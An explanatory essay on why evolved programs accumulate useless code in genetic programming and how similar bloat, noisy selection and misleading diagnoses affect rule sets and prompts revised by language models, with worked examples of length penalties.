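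Tackett's (1994) doctoral dissertation, *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, measured how common hitchhiking is. He built a problem in which programs earned points only for containing particular patterns, so he knew in advance what every piece of code was worth. His software recorded every subexpression that appeared in a population of 250 programs, along with the average fitness of the programs containing it. That average is closely related to the covariance between carrying a subexpression (z) and fitness (w). Cov(z, w) equals p, the fraction of programs that carry the subexpression, times the difference between the carriers' mean fitness and the population's. Ranking code by the carriers' average fitness therefore reproduces any errors in selection.

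In one run, only two of the nine top-ranked subexpressions had any real worth, and the top one was the number 3.360636. Programs containing it had reached the same peak average fitness as those containing the useful code, and it appeared more often. Tackett noticed that timing helped to distinguish useful code from hitchhikers, because useful code had a high average as soon as it appeared, while hitchhikers reached theirs some generations later. In another run, the search found the complete solution, which received a full score only if the program contained nothing else. Programs with surplus code were then at a disadvantage, and the hitchhikers in the top nine had disappeared by generation 18.

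Tackett also used hitchhiking to explain bloat. A useful piece of code can sit inside endlessly many larger expressions that add nothing to it, so a crossover that passes it on intact will usually pass on some extra material. Bloat depends on selection by fitness. When Tackett compared six combinations of selection and crossover, programs grew under all of them except the one in which both were random, and in the first few generations they grew faster under stronger selection.

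Useless code can hitchhike only while the useful code it accompanies is still spreading. Once every program has the same score, every clause has zero covariance with the score, so hitchhiking should stop. But Langdon found that programs can keep growing after that point.

### Protection from crossover

Crossover damages programs more often than it improves them, but it does no harm when it cuts introns, the code that doesn't affect a program's output. If C of a program's N nodes affect its output, a random crossover point falls on working code with probability C/N. In a program of 50 nodes that are all in use, this probability is 1. Adding 450 useless nodes lowers it to 1/10. Both programs get the same score, but the longer one leaves more working offspring, so its descendants take over the population. Banzhaf and Bakurov trace this idea to several papers from the mid-1990s, including one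 by Peter Nordin and Banzhaf.

An intron of this sort differs from a hitchhiker because it helps cause its own spread. In the covariance equation, w must now count working offspring, and the intron raises w without changing the score. The intron protects the program during breeding, so a reader who correctly identifies its function still learns nothing about the robot's behaviour.

*The Struggle for Existence* (Stevenson, 2023) tested this explanation by removing the protection. Its simulated agents forage on a grid, and each runs a program of up to 27 one-letter instructions for looking, moving and reproducing. An agent can carry out only a few instructions per turn, so running a useless one wastes part of the turn, and programs with fewer such instructions generally outcompeted those with more. In one unusual setting, however, reproduction was free and always succeeded, and every agent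 died within its first turn. Agents in this setting could run only two instructions per turn, so any instruction after the second never ran.

The two-letter program "reproduce, move" soon dominated that population. After 20,000 generations, longer programs that carried out exactly the same instructions displaced it. One reproduction in 30 mutated a single position in the program, and in a long program that position was usually in the part that never ran. Stevenson then gave each instruction its own chance of mutating, so extra length no longer protected the first two, and the longer programs lost their advantage. This is good evidence that protection alone can make useless code spread, but it comes from one representative run of each version in a strange setting. The agents also reproduced without crossover, so the result shows only protection from mutation.

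Langdon's much longer runs do use crossover, and nothing else. His 500 programs evolved to imitate a six-input multiplexer, a circuit in which two inputs select which of the other four becomes the output. There are only 64 possible inputs, and Langdon tested every program on all of them, so code that did nothing in the tests could do nothing anywhere. In a typical run, every program was perfect by generation 312. These are two typical trees from later in that run:

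| Generation | Instructions in the tree | Instructions that affect the output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15,495 | 111 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 16,831 | 141 | 0.8% |

By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the working code still lay within a group of 721 nodes around the root. Almost all the programs had 82 working nodes in common.

Most of this useless code ran. Langdon explains that every logic gate loses some information. An AND gate with two different input variables is true in only a quarter of cases, so you can't always tell from its output what the inputs were. After enough layers, no information may be left, and the branch then gives the same answer in all 64 cases. These constants formed a ring around the working code, and crossover could cut up the enormous branches beneath them without harming the program.

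According to the published counts, 99.6% of crossovers in the 500 generations after generation 312 changed only code beneath a constant, and about one in 260 of those produced a worse program. Of the other crossovers, about two in each generation, 40% produced a worse program.

Langdon's account also fits the later growth in size. About two thirds of generations still contained at least one damaged program, and 90% of the damaged programs had inherited their root from a parent that was smaller than average, so selection against them mostly removed descendants of smaller trees. If this drives growth, growth should stop when trees are so large that crossover hits working code less than once per generation, which happens when tree size roughly equals the number of programs times the number of working nodes. Langdon tested this with populations of 50, for which he expected a limit near 25,000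 nodes. Over 100,000 generations, the largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes but shrank again, and the median of the average tree sizes was 42,507. Langdon acknowledges that the fit is loose, but unlimited growth would have looked very different.

Tackett had found evidence against the protection theory. Programs grew faster in those of his runs where each pair of parents produced ten offspring and only the best two survived. If the theory were right, they should have grown more slowly, because this selection removes most of the damage before it reaches the next generation, making padding less useful.

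### Removal bias

In a dissertation on the causes of code growth, Soule tested protection on three problems from different fields and concluded that it was a definite cause but could not account for all of the growth. In *Removal Bias*, Soule and Foster (1998) proposed another cause, an asymmetry in crossover, which removes one branch and inserts another. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (Naik and Dabhi, 2013) explains that if the offspring is to keep its parent's fitness, the removed branch must lie entirely within useless code, while the inserted branch can be any size.

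Suppose a program contains one useless branch of five nodes. A harmless crossover can remove at most those five, but it can replace them with 30. Offspring that survive with their score intact are therefore larger than their parents on average. Their useless region is also larger, so the next harmless removal can be larger too. Soule found that this bias occurred and was large enough to account for the growth that protection had left unexplained.

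Langdon's data suggest that removal bias plays a smaller part in very long runs. Of 6,695 damaged offspring in a typical run, 3,428 were smaller than the parent that gave them their root and 2,018 were larger, so damage is associated with losing code. But he found that this effect was tiny compared with the effect of the parents themselves being small. Removal bias also requires some useless code to be present already, so it can explain how an intron grows but not how the first one arose.

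### More long programs than short ones

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered another explanation in 1998. As Banzhaf and Bakurov summarise it, once a search can no longer find better programs, it becomes a random search among equally good ones, most of which are long. This explanation does not depend on damage.

There are far more long ways to write a program than short ones. For example, adding zeros to the program `x` doesn't change what it computes. With one zero there are two ways to write it, `x + 0` and `0 + x`. With two zeros there are six, because the additions can be grouped in two ways and `x` can stand in any of three places. Three zeros give 20 ways, and ten give 184,756. Even a search with no bias towards length would therefore almost never end on the shortest version.

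This fits Tackett's finding that programs did not grow when selection ignored fitness. Without selection for fitness, nothing keeps the search among programs that work, so very short programs are as likely to be kept as any others. But the number of long programs is the same for every search method, so it cannot by itself explain why growth differs between methods. Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, replaced crossover with a table of weights. A weight goes up when the best programs use the corresponding building step and down when the worst ones do. The computer then uses the table to write each new generation from scratch. Average program size stayed almost constant, while in ordinary genetic programming on the same problem it suddenly rose exponentially. So an abundance of long programs leads to bloat only if the search can drift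 into them, which happens easily when each new program is an altered copy of an existing one.

Langdon's later runs also show the limits of the theory. Once nearly all the multiplexer programs were perfect, their average size fell as well as rose, sometimes for many generations in a row.

### Crossover bias

In 2007, Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli drew attention to how crossover changes the spread of program sizes. If two 15-node programs exchange an 11-node branch for a single node, their offspring have 5 and 25 nodes, which still average 15. But if the task requires at least ten nodes, the smaller program fails and selection discards it, so only the 25-node program has offspring. Banzhaf and Bakurov report that Dignum and Poli worked out the distribution of sizes that repeated crossover produces when fitness plays no part, and confirmed it by experiment. Short programs are heavily over-represented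 in that distribution, so selection removes many programs that are too short to work.

Langdon compared the tree sizes at generation 2,500 of a multiplexer run with the predictions of a related formula. The formula was about right on the peak and tails of the distribution, but some groups of trees were much closer in size than random crossover allows. This suggests that the small amount of remaining selection still affected their size.

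Crossover bias can't explain growth in Stevenson's agents, which evolved without crossover. Banzhaf and Bakurov also found larger trees when they used mutation for 80% of changes and crossover for 20% than when they reversed the proportions, the opposite of what they had expected. They interpret this as mutation being more destructive than crossover in their experiments, which would be some evidence for the protection explanation.

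Several of these processes can run at once, and no experiment here measures how much each contributes. It matters more to someone reading an evolved program that none of them requires the surplus code to contribute to the program's behaviour. All except hitchhiking can continue after the search has stopped improving, so a longer run may return a program that performs no better and has more code to read.

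### How much remains after simplification

Banzhaf and Bakurov set out to extract the working part automatically. They distinguish the genotype, the tree that mutation and crossover alter, from the phenotype, the part that determines the output. Their method records what every branch computes on every training example. It then finds the largest branch that has a smaller equivalent anywhere in the tree, replaces it with the smallest equivalent, and repeats this until no such pairs are left. For example, it can replace `x + x + x` with a `3 × x` from another part of the tree, or a branch that always equals zero with a zero.

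The experiments covered five prediction problems with real data. Each problem had 30 runs of 100 generations, with a population of 100 and no limit on tree depth. Exact simplification made the average tree two to three times smaller. Approximate simplification, which treats two branches as equivalent if their outputs are close, made trees 10 to 20 times smaller.

The working part of Langdon's trees was less than a hundredth of the whole. His runs were longer, and logic gates discard information more readily than arithmetic does. Adding 0.001 to a prediction changes it slightly, so an exact method has to keep the branch that produced the 0.001, even if that branch isn't useful.

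Approximate simplification would be more useful to a reader than exact simplification, but it damages the programs that people most want to read. It raised the population's average fitness, but the best programs barely improved over the whole run. The best program for a data set on concrete contained a branch multiplied by zero, which exact simplification removed without loss. The three coarsest approximations reduced the same program to a single, practically useless node. The best programs apparently do better because of many small contributions that each look negligible. A summary that keeps only the major clauses of a rule set could fail in the same way.

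Banzhaf and Bakurov describe the simplified programs as much easier to interpret. That is reasonable but untested, because they measured size, error and variety and did not ask anyone to read the programs. Even the exactly simplified programs grew during the runs, though much more slowly than the full trees, so removing all the useless code does not guarantee a short program.

When they used mostly mutation, nearly all the trees in a population of 100 were different, but after 40 to 50 generations approximate simplification reduced them to between 15 and 25 distinct programs. So if an auditor finds the same idea in a dozen differently worded rule sets, they may all be the same rule set once simplified.

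"Exact" also means only that the outputs match on the training examples, so the method will remove a branch that matters only for other inputs. Langdon could rule this out because he tested all 64 inputs. If a warehouse robot's training examples never include a broken lift, exact simplification would delete "If the lift fails, use the ramp" along with the real introns.

### Whether introns help the search

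Ratle and Sebag report that in earlier work, pruning introns in every generation, which should save computing time, significantly lowered the performance of genetic programming. The usual explanation is that introns protect a program's working code, which would otherwise be exposed to every crossover. Stevenson suggests that long stretches of code that never run could also supply material for later adaptations, although his experiment did not test this.

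Padding also hinders the search. Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that if bloat makes it harder to damage a program, it also makes it harder to improve one. Langdon's populations, for example, went tens or even hundreds of generations at a time with every program scoring the same. His programs were already perfect, so this stability did no harm, but a search that becomes this stable before it finds a good solution will waste most of its remaining effort. In *Going Back to our Roots*, Timmis, Amos and colleagues attribute both positive and negative effects to the growth of neutral code.

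Ratle and Sebag designed their search without crossover partly to find out whether introns are valuable in themselves. They reasoned that if so, their method would either produce introns anyway or perform much worse. The method did not produce them, and the better of its two versions recovered the exact physical law behind the data, apart from algebraic rearrangement, in five of 20 runs. Streeter likewise argues in *The Root Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* that someone who understands the pressures behind code growth can eliminate it and improve performance at the same time.

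These findings are compatible with the damage from pruning. Introns help a search that often breaks programs when it changes them, but they help much less when the search alters programs more carefully or writes new ones from scratch. Stevenson's experiment is a small-scale example, since one change to the mutation procedure removed the whole benefit of the extra code. The pruning results don't settle whether penalties on length do the same harm, because penalties affect which candidates become parents and don't alter the programs.

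An engineer who only wants a readable result can leave the introns in place during the search and simplify a copy of the best program afterwards. Banzhaf and Bakurov worked with copies throughout so that their measurements would not disturb the evolution they were studying. Sometimes the best program has little to remove. In Ratle and Sebag's runs of ordinary genetic programming, it ended up very small even though the average program became enormous.

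## What changes when a language model writes the mutations

Unlike random mutation and crossover, a language model is given the rule set, usually with a description of its performance, and writes a new version meant to do better. This could make it much better than chance at finding the clause responsible for a failure. Experiments so far suggest that it sometimes is, but that it is poor at identifying clauses that do nothing.

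### One step of the search

At each step of Kumar and colleagues' search, the program picks a parent constitution, usually favouring high scorers but choosing at random one time in ten. It then sends a language model the parent's full text, along with its overall score, productivity percentage and conflict rate. The prompt ends with an instruction to improve the constitution and to consider whether the rules are specific enough, whether their priority order is the best one, and whether agents are wasting turns.

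The model returns a complete new constitution. The program runs two simulations with it and averages their scores. It stores constitutions in a grid with eight columns for the number of rules and eight rows for the score, and it keeps a new one if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the one already there. Thirty rounds on three islands produce 90 revisions and 180 simulations.

Three numbers give the model little information about what went wrong. A productivity of 31% shows that the projects are unfinished, but not that one agent carried wood around for six turns. Kumar and colleagues write that the optimiser also analyses action logs, but the prompt they print has no place for them. The model therefore has to guess which rule is at fault. Nothing in the prompt suggests deleting a rule, and the question about specificity encourages adding detail.

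Other systems give the model different information. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) gives it one failed problem, the agent's full response and the correct answer, and tells it to diagnose the failure before rewriting the instructions. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves the guidance files that coding agents read before they start work. It shows the model no failures and tells it to reword, reorder or combine steps and vary the style. Each new file also inherits its parent's past scores, which count towards its average, so a useless section added in the latest revision shares the credit for results from before it existed.

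### What carries over from genetic programming

Hitchhiking is unchanged, because the program still scores and copies whole texts. Length still isn't penalized, since Kumar and colleagues' score doesn't depend on the number of rules, and their grid reserves space for long constitutions, which compete only with others of similar length. There are also still far more long rule sets that work than short ones.

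The explanations that depend on random crossover don't hold in their original form. A language model doesn't cut a text at a random point and swap in a branch of arbitrary size, so removal bias and crossover bias don't apply, and padding doesn't protect the working clauses just by taking up more of the text. Rewriting can still do damage, and Kumar and colleagues report that good constitutions did not survive a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes the model's choice of words more random.

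When a language model writes the mutations, useless clauses are in good English and often come with a reason. In genetic programming, a branch multiplied by zero looks odd to anyone who finds it. A language model asked to improve the warehouse robots might add, "Before collecting an order, check that its label is legible, so that misread labels do not cause failed deliveries." If the simulation has no labels, the clause has no effect, but it looks like the work of someone who has seen deliveries fail, and the reader has no way of knowing otherwise.

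Jiang and colleagues found something similar in one of their evolved files, which had 16 sections and cut the average program that an agent wrote from 1,041 characters to 454. Four of the sections, on the agent's process and budget, clearly contributed little to this reduction, although they sound like a sensible way to keep code short. When Jiang and colleagues removed all four, the average program became five characters shorter, a difference that means nothing with only 40 tasks.

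### How often a useless clause passes

Suppose a revision adds one clause that has no effect on the average score. Runs under Kumar and colleagues' human-written constitution had a standard deviation of 0.05, so an average of two runs has a standard error of 0.05/√2, or about 0.035. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of

√(0.05²/2 + 0.05²/2) = 0.05.

Because the true difference is zero, the measured difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and a program that keeps whichever candidate scores higher will keep the useless clause half the time. Extra runs don't change this. They only help with clauses that do have an effect, as these figures show for normally distributed scores:

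| True effect of the clause on the score | Chance of passing, two runs each | Chance of passing, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 16% | 1% |
| −0.02 | 34% | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.02 | 66% | 81% |
| +0.05 | 84% | 99% |

With two runs per candidate, the search accepts a clause that lowers the score by 0.02 about a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 50 runs per candidate. Scores under the best evolved constitution varied much less, so comparisons between rule sets like it are more precise.

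These odds assume that the parent is scored again for each comparison. In practice, a search usually keeps the parent's old score, which is likely to have been lucky if the parent has just won. Among n equally good candidates, the last has a 1/n chance of scoring highest. If a search kept only the best score so far, it would therefore accept about three of 30 useless revisions in a row (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/31 ≈ 3.0). Its recorded best score would rise by about 0.07 without any real improvement. Kumar and colleagues' winner averaged only 0.021 less over ten runs than it had scored during the search, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of its lead.

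In genetic programming, an intron leaves the score unchanged, so a program that accepts only strictly higher scores will reject it. This safeguard fails with language models even when nothing is random. He made ten copies of a set of instructions that differed only in their blank space and had each model always choose its most likely next word. Accuracy on the test questions changed by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points for one model and between −1.7 and +4.2 for another. A clause that means nothing to the task can therefore also raise the score and be accepted.

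Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much this kind of selection inflates scores. Small Qwen models wrote four revisions of their own instructions at a time, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Even if all four were only as good as the current version, with independent errors, the best of them would beat it by chance four times in five. In fact most were worse. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of revisions were real improvements, as measured on 600 separate questions. With 16 questions for selection, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the separate ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

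One remedy is to require a minimum improvement. *HERO* (2026) compares prompts on the same examples and accepts a change only if the estimated gain exceeds 0.01. With the noise in Kumar and colleagues' simulation, that margin would only lower a useless clause's chance of passing from 50% to 42%. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules, including one that required the winner to pass a second test on the other half of the questions, but none reliably did better over a whole run than keeping whatever scored higher.

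A prompt can also change a model's behaviour without improving the score that matters. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 optimised prompts for classifying online comments improved accuracy on the worst-served group by 0.019, less than the 0.027 that the best of 36 would gain by luck. Yet 31 of the 36 prompts measurably changed a different measure of accuracy, 14 for the better and 17 for the worse. Many of the clauses in those prompts must therefore have affected the model's behaviour, but not in the way the optimiser was meant to achieve.

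### Feedback with the wrong answers

A reason attached to a clause would be more credible if it came from an accurate diagnosis. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much accuracy matters by giving the optimiser false information. In the methods it studied, a language model criticises the answers that a prompt produced, and the criticism guides the next revision of the prompt. People who use these methods compare the criticism to a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust a neural network during training. If the comparison holds, wrong answers in the training data should push the prompt in the wrong direction.

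Melcer and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise its prompts for ten steps on expert-level science questions, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced the correct answers to the training questions with wrong ones. They made 12 comparisons between runs with right and wrong answers, covering the three tasks, two methods of writing revisions, and searches with and without a selection step. Wrong answers did not significantly reduce performance in any of them.

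The evidence is much stronger for the searches without selection, which Melcer and colleagues ran 30 times per condition. Each of those comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). The searches with selection had only five runs per condition and a 12% chance of detecting an effect that size, so their null results are almost uninformative. Smaller losses could have gone undetected in both. The feedback did make some difference, since leaving out the answers altogether significantly reduced accuracy on the liar puzzles when there was no selection step.

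Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. A model can produce such advice even when the answers it sees are wrong.

They also traced the origin of one clause in their most successful prompt for the liar puzzles. The prompt had eight sections, and tests that removed or isolated each one showed that the third mattered most. That section includes the sentence "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", which is false, because in some puzzles it is impossible to tell whether a character is lying. The clause helps because Claude answers "unknown" far too often. It arose after a second model, acting as critic, wrongly declared that all three characters in a puzzle were telling the truth. When the optimiser had the real answers,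 it usually wrote softer and more accurate advice about trying several approaches first, which worked less well.

General advice can also go with worse results. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, collected 19,803 pairs of consecutive prompts from three optimisers, along with the change in accuracy from one to the next. They ran their main tests on 2,095 of the pairs, adjusting for differences in the earlier prompt, and used the rest as a rough check on the direction of the effects. Four associations out of 75 survived correction for multiple tests:

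| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Associated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adds phrases such as "make sure to" or "ensure" | Mathematics | −0.103 |
| Adds instructions to be brief or simple | Logic | −0.083 |
| Adds redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential reasoning | −0.060 |
| Adds encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +0.062 |

One of the phrases in the first row was "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly", which few reviewers would object to. The figure for mathematics comes mainly from one of two sets of problems, where the unadjusted difference was −0.277, compared with −0.019 on the other.

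Like the covariance that drives selection, Gong and Wen's estimates mix the effect of a phrase with the effects of whatever tends to appear alongside it, so none of these figures isolates the causal role of a clause. An optimiser may add "make sure to" mostly when a prompt is already performing badly, and it usually makes several changes at once.

### Whether a revision repairs the failure behind it

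He asked whether a revision helps with the particular failure that prompted it. If the revised agent succeeds on task t, let Y(t) be 1, and otherwise 0. For a revision made in response to failure e, He computed

d = Y(e) − the average of Y over the parent's other failures.

If the system picks e at random and the edit is unrelated to e, d should average zero. A positive average means the edits target the failures the model was shown.

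The first test used public records from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite agent code, usually their own, and a benchmark score determines which versions the system develops further. Of 145 revisions, 12 fixed the failure they targeted, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The fix rate was 8.3% for targeted failures and 11.6% for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of ten percentage points and a 72% chance of detecting one of six, so it could have missed a small advantage.

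The system's design may explain this result. One model reads the log of a failure and has instructions to propose an improvement that is not specific to that failure. A coding agent that never sees the failure then implements the proposal. He found that three failures, for two parents, led to the same suggestion, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A change like this could help with every failure equally and still have a d of zero.

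Even so, the system's best agent went from solving 20% of the benchmark's tasks to 50%. A typical revision fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. He simulated the same search with revisions whose effects averaged zero, keeping only the spread and the selection procedure, and the best agent reached a median of 51%. Selection could have produced the improvement even if the real revisions were no better than random ones, though the simulation doesn't prove that they were. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the explanations written along the way were correct.

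### The rules that no diagnosis blamed

A controlled experiment by He did find that revisions targeted the failures that prompted them. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following short written instructions. The same model then revised the instructions, this time after seeing a failed question and its correct answer. A revision fixed the question that prompted it 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other failed questions, so the content of the feedback mattered.

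But the revised instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 19 points. Many revisions rewrote a line about keeping answers short and ending them in a set format, and the agent then hit the length limit or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. More lenient scoring and a higher length limit reduced the loss to about ten points.

He also planted three bad rules in the instructions:

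- round arithmetic results to the nearest ten;
- write counts as words;
- answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return".

The first lowered accuracy on arithmetic from 80% to 27%, and the second lowered accuracy on counting from 90% to 0%. The agent ignored the third, so that clause had no effect, and He knew its exact position and history.

Of 28 revisions prompted by a specific failure, one removed the navigation rule. This is to be expected when feedback is based on failures, because a rule that does nothing never causes one and so gives the model no reason to examine it. Random mutation, by contrast, changes useless code in proportion to its length. When He gave the model no failure to work from, all four revisions dropped the navigation rule, but only because they rewrote everything, and accuracy fell by an average of 12 points.

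The harmful rules were also hard to remove. He examined the model's written diagnosis in 18 cases where one of them had caused the failure, and none identified the rule as wrong. In five of the six rounding cases, the diagnosis attributed the failure to the agent rounding when the question didn't call for it. The revisions then limited the rule to questions that ask for rounding, which solved the problem. In the 12 count cases, seven diagnoses mentioned the rule, and six of those wrongly described the agent as breaking it. The agent had followed the rule by writing "five" where the answer was "5". None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

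An auditor who read one of those diagnoses would believe the opposite of what was true. The model had been told to preserve rules about the format of the final answer, which might have kept it from changing the counting rule, so He repeated the test and allowed the model to change that rule. One revision in 11 fixed the problem, up from none. The numbers are small, one person did the coding, and the model has four billion parameters. Larger models may diagnose much better, but He's results show that a clear and specific explanation can accompany a revision that makes things worse.

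The bad rules unexpectedly helped preserve the line about length and format. With them in place, 24 of 28 revisions left that line alone, compared with nine of 27 without them, and overall accuracy rose by five points. The model probably focused on the rule that looked wrong and so rewrote less of the rest. Introns protect working code in genetic programming in a similar way, except that here the surplus text has to look suspicious.

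### Learning one rule at a time

The second study by He suggests that knowing where to edit matters at least as much as the feedback. It divided the instructions into sections, prevented edits to the line about format, and tested the edited instructions on new questions. Showing Qwen3-4B the actual failure rather than a similar one raised its repair rate by 20 points. For Phi-4-mini, the gain was seven points and not significant.

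Qwen repaired more of the damage when he restricted where it could make changes. When he gave it a failure unrelated to arithmetic and let it rewrite everything, its revisions repaired 8% of the test questions that the rounding rule had spoiled. When it could change only the arithmetic section, they repaired 65%, even though the feedback was just as irrelevant. Over eight rounds of revision and selection, Qwen removed the rounding rule with or without this restriction, and accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points. So a search can eliminate a bad rule if the damage is large enough to show up in the score. Instructions without a planted rule barely improved.

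*MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a constitution, a list of rules, for finding private information in documents. The list starts empty and changes through small edits. At each step, one model applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents, and another examines the mistakes and decides whether to add, edit or remove a single rule. The program tests the new list on the same eight documents and accepts it only if the score rises.

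This should make it easier to tell how much each rule contributes. When the program accepts an added rule, the before-and-after comparison estimates F(R) − F(R − c), the contribution of that one clause. In Kumar and colleagues' search, a revision can change all seven rules at once, and the effects of the individual changes can't be separated using the score. A new rule in *MAC* also can't be accepted because of other changes made in the same step.

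The method works well by the usual measures, beating two leading prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPRO, in eight of nine combinations of model size and document type. On legal documents with the largest model, it scored 67.3 out of 100, compared with 50.1 for GEPA and 44.3 for MIPRO. It learned an average of nine rules, which is few enough to check by hand.

But a test on only eight documents is noisy. When a proposal fails, the system tries again with more random wording, up to a fixed limit, and with each attempt a useless rule can pass by luck. Thareja and colleagues found a lot of repetition and a bias towards adding rules with the smallest models, and much less of both with the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

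A rule's contribution can also change after the system has accepted it. Suppose a rule to mark dates of birth helps when the system adds it, and ten steps later the system adds a broader rule to mark all personal dates. The first rule is now redundant, but the system measured its contribution before the second one existed. The system can remove rules, but it chooses its edits by looking at mistakes, and a redundant rule doesn't cause any. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that rules can interact in unexpected ways as a constitution grows, and that longer constitutions are harder to audit, but they did not test either point.

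## Penalties on length and what they remove

A preference for shorter rule sets gives a search a reason to drop a redundant rule even though the rule never causes a mistake. Genetic programmers call any such preference parsimony pressure, and they have several ways of applying it. Suppose five rule sets for warehouse robots are competing to become parents:

| Set | Clauses | Orders delivered |
|---|---|---|
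| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 12 |
| E | 12 | 11 |

### Ways to favour shorter rule sets

The best-known method, which the genetic programming pioneer John Koza suggested, subtracts a fixed amount for every clause. If f is a rule set's score and ℓ its length, the search selects on

f − cℓ.

The constant c sets how many orders a clause must add to the score to be worth keeping. With c = 0.5, D leads B by 7 to 6. With c = 1, B leads D by 3 to 2, so the search gives up three orders to save four clauses. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) stresses how much depends on this choice, and reports that a constant value gives only partial control over average length. Ratle and Sebag add that the best value may differ between the beginning and the end of a run.

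A tie-break needs no such constant, because the search prefers the shorter candidate only when two candidates score the same. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) call this lexicographic parsimony pressure in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*. It would change nothing here, because no two of the five sets tie. Programs that give the same output every time often tie, but rule sets for language-model agents rarely do, because a search scores them by averaging a few noisy runs. Some searches therefore sort scores into bands and treat all scores within a band as equal. The bands also hide small real gains. If a clause adds one order but the versions with and without it land in the same band, the search drops the clause.

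A search can also treat score and length as separate goals and keep the Pareto front, which is every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. Set C drops out because B is shorter and delivers more, and E drops out because of D. That leaves A, B and D, and a person can then decide whether D's three extra orders justify four more clauses.

Riccardo Poli's Tarpeian method randomly selects some of the candidates that are longer than average and gives them a very low score without testing them. The average here is eight clauses, so D and E, which are longer, could be rejected. If the method rejects each such candidate with a probability of 30%, there is a 30% chance that the search never tests D, its best rule set. Skipping tests saves computation, which matters when every test is a 40-turn simulation with six language models.

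### A penalty that adjusts itself

Poli also worked on the problem of choosing c. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, start from the Price equation, which describes how selection spreads a clause. The same equation applies to length. If the search picks parents in proportion to their scores, selection changes the average length by Cov(ℓ, f)/f̄, where f̄ is the mean score. Replacing f with the penalised score changes the covariance to

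Cov(ℓ, f − cℓ) = Cov(ℓ, f) − c·Var(ℓ).

This is zero, and selection causes no growth, when

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ).

The five rule sets have a mean length of 8 and a mean score of 9. The covariance is (16 + 0 + 0 + 6 + 8)/5 = 6, and the variance of the lengths is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16)/5 = 8. Without a penalty, the average length would therefore grow by 6/9, or about two thirds of a clause, in one generation. The penalty that prevents this is 6/8 = 0.75 per clause:

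| Set | Clauses | Score | Expected copies, no penalty | Penalised score | Expected copies, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.89 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 1.33 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| E | 12 | 11 | 1.22 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The average length, weighted by the expected copies in the last column, is still eight clauses. The penalty nearly halves E's expected copies and increases those of B and D.

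The search recalculates c in every generation. Suppose that five later sets with these same lengths all deliver 12 orders. Length and score no longer vary together, so the right value of c is zero. A search that had fixed c at 0.75 would cut the average length from eight clauses to seven in a single generation. When shorter sets score better, c is negative and the method rewards length, because it is designed to hold the average length steady rather than to make rule sets as short as possible.

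Poli and McPhee also let the average grow in some phases of a run and forced it to shrink in others, and they report tight control throughout. To change the average length by δ, the same algebra gives

c = (Cov(ℓ, f) − δ·f̄) / (Var(ℓ) − δ·ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the mean length. Losing half a clause takes c = (6 + 4.5)/(8 + 4) = 0.875. At that setting B scores 3.75 and D only 3.25, so the rule set that delivers the most orders is no longer the favourite. HeuristicLab, an open-source optimisation package, includes a variant with Cov(ℓ, ℓᵏ) in place of the variance, so that a user who sets k above 1 can penalise the longest candidates more heavily.

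These formulas cover only selection and assume that breeding leaves the average length unchanged. This is true when two trees swap branches, because one gains what the other loses. The assumption fails if a language model revises the rule sets and tends to add text. If its revisions add half a clause on average, δ has to be −0.5 to keep the average length constant.

### What the pressure costs the search

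Luke and Panait (2006), in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, tested nine methods, including some they had invented, on four problems. They added each method to the usual limit on how deep a program's tree can grow, and found that combining a limit with a penalty generally worked better than using either alone. The best method varied from problem to problem. Naik and Dabhi compared four methods on six problems and found that each had its strengths. They improved the double tournament, which selects parents once by score and once by size, by adding the Tarpeian method.

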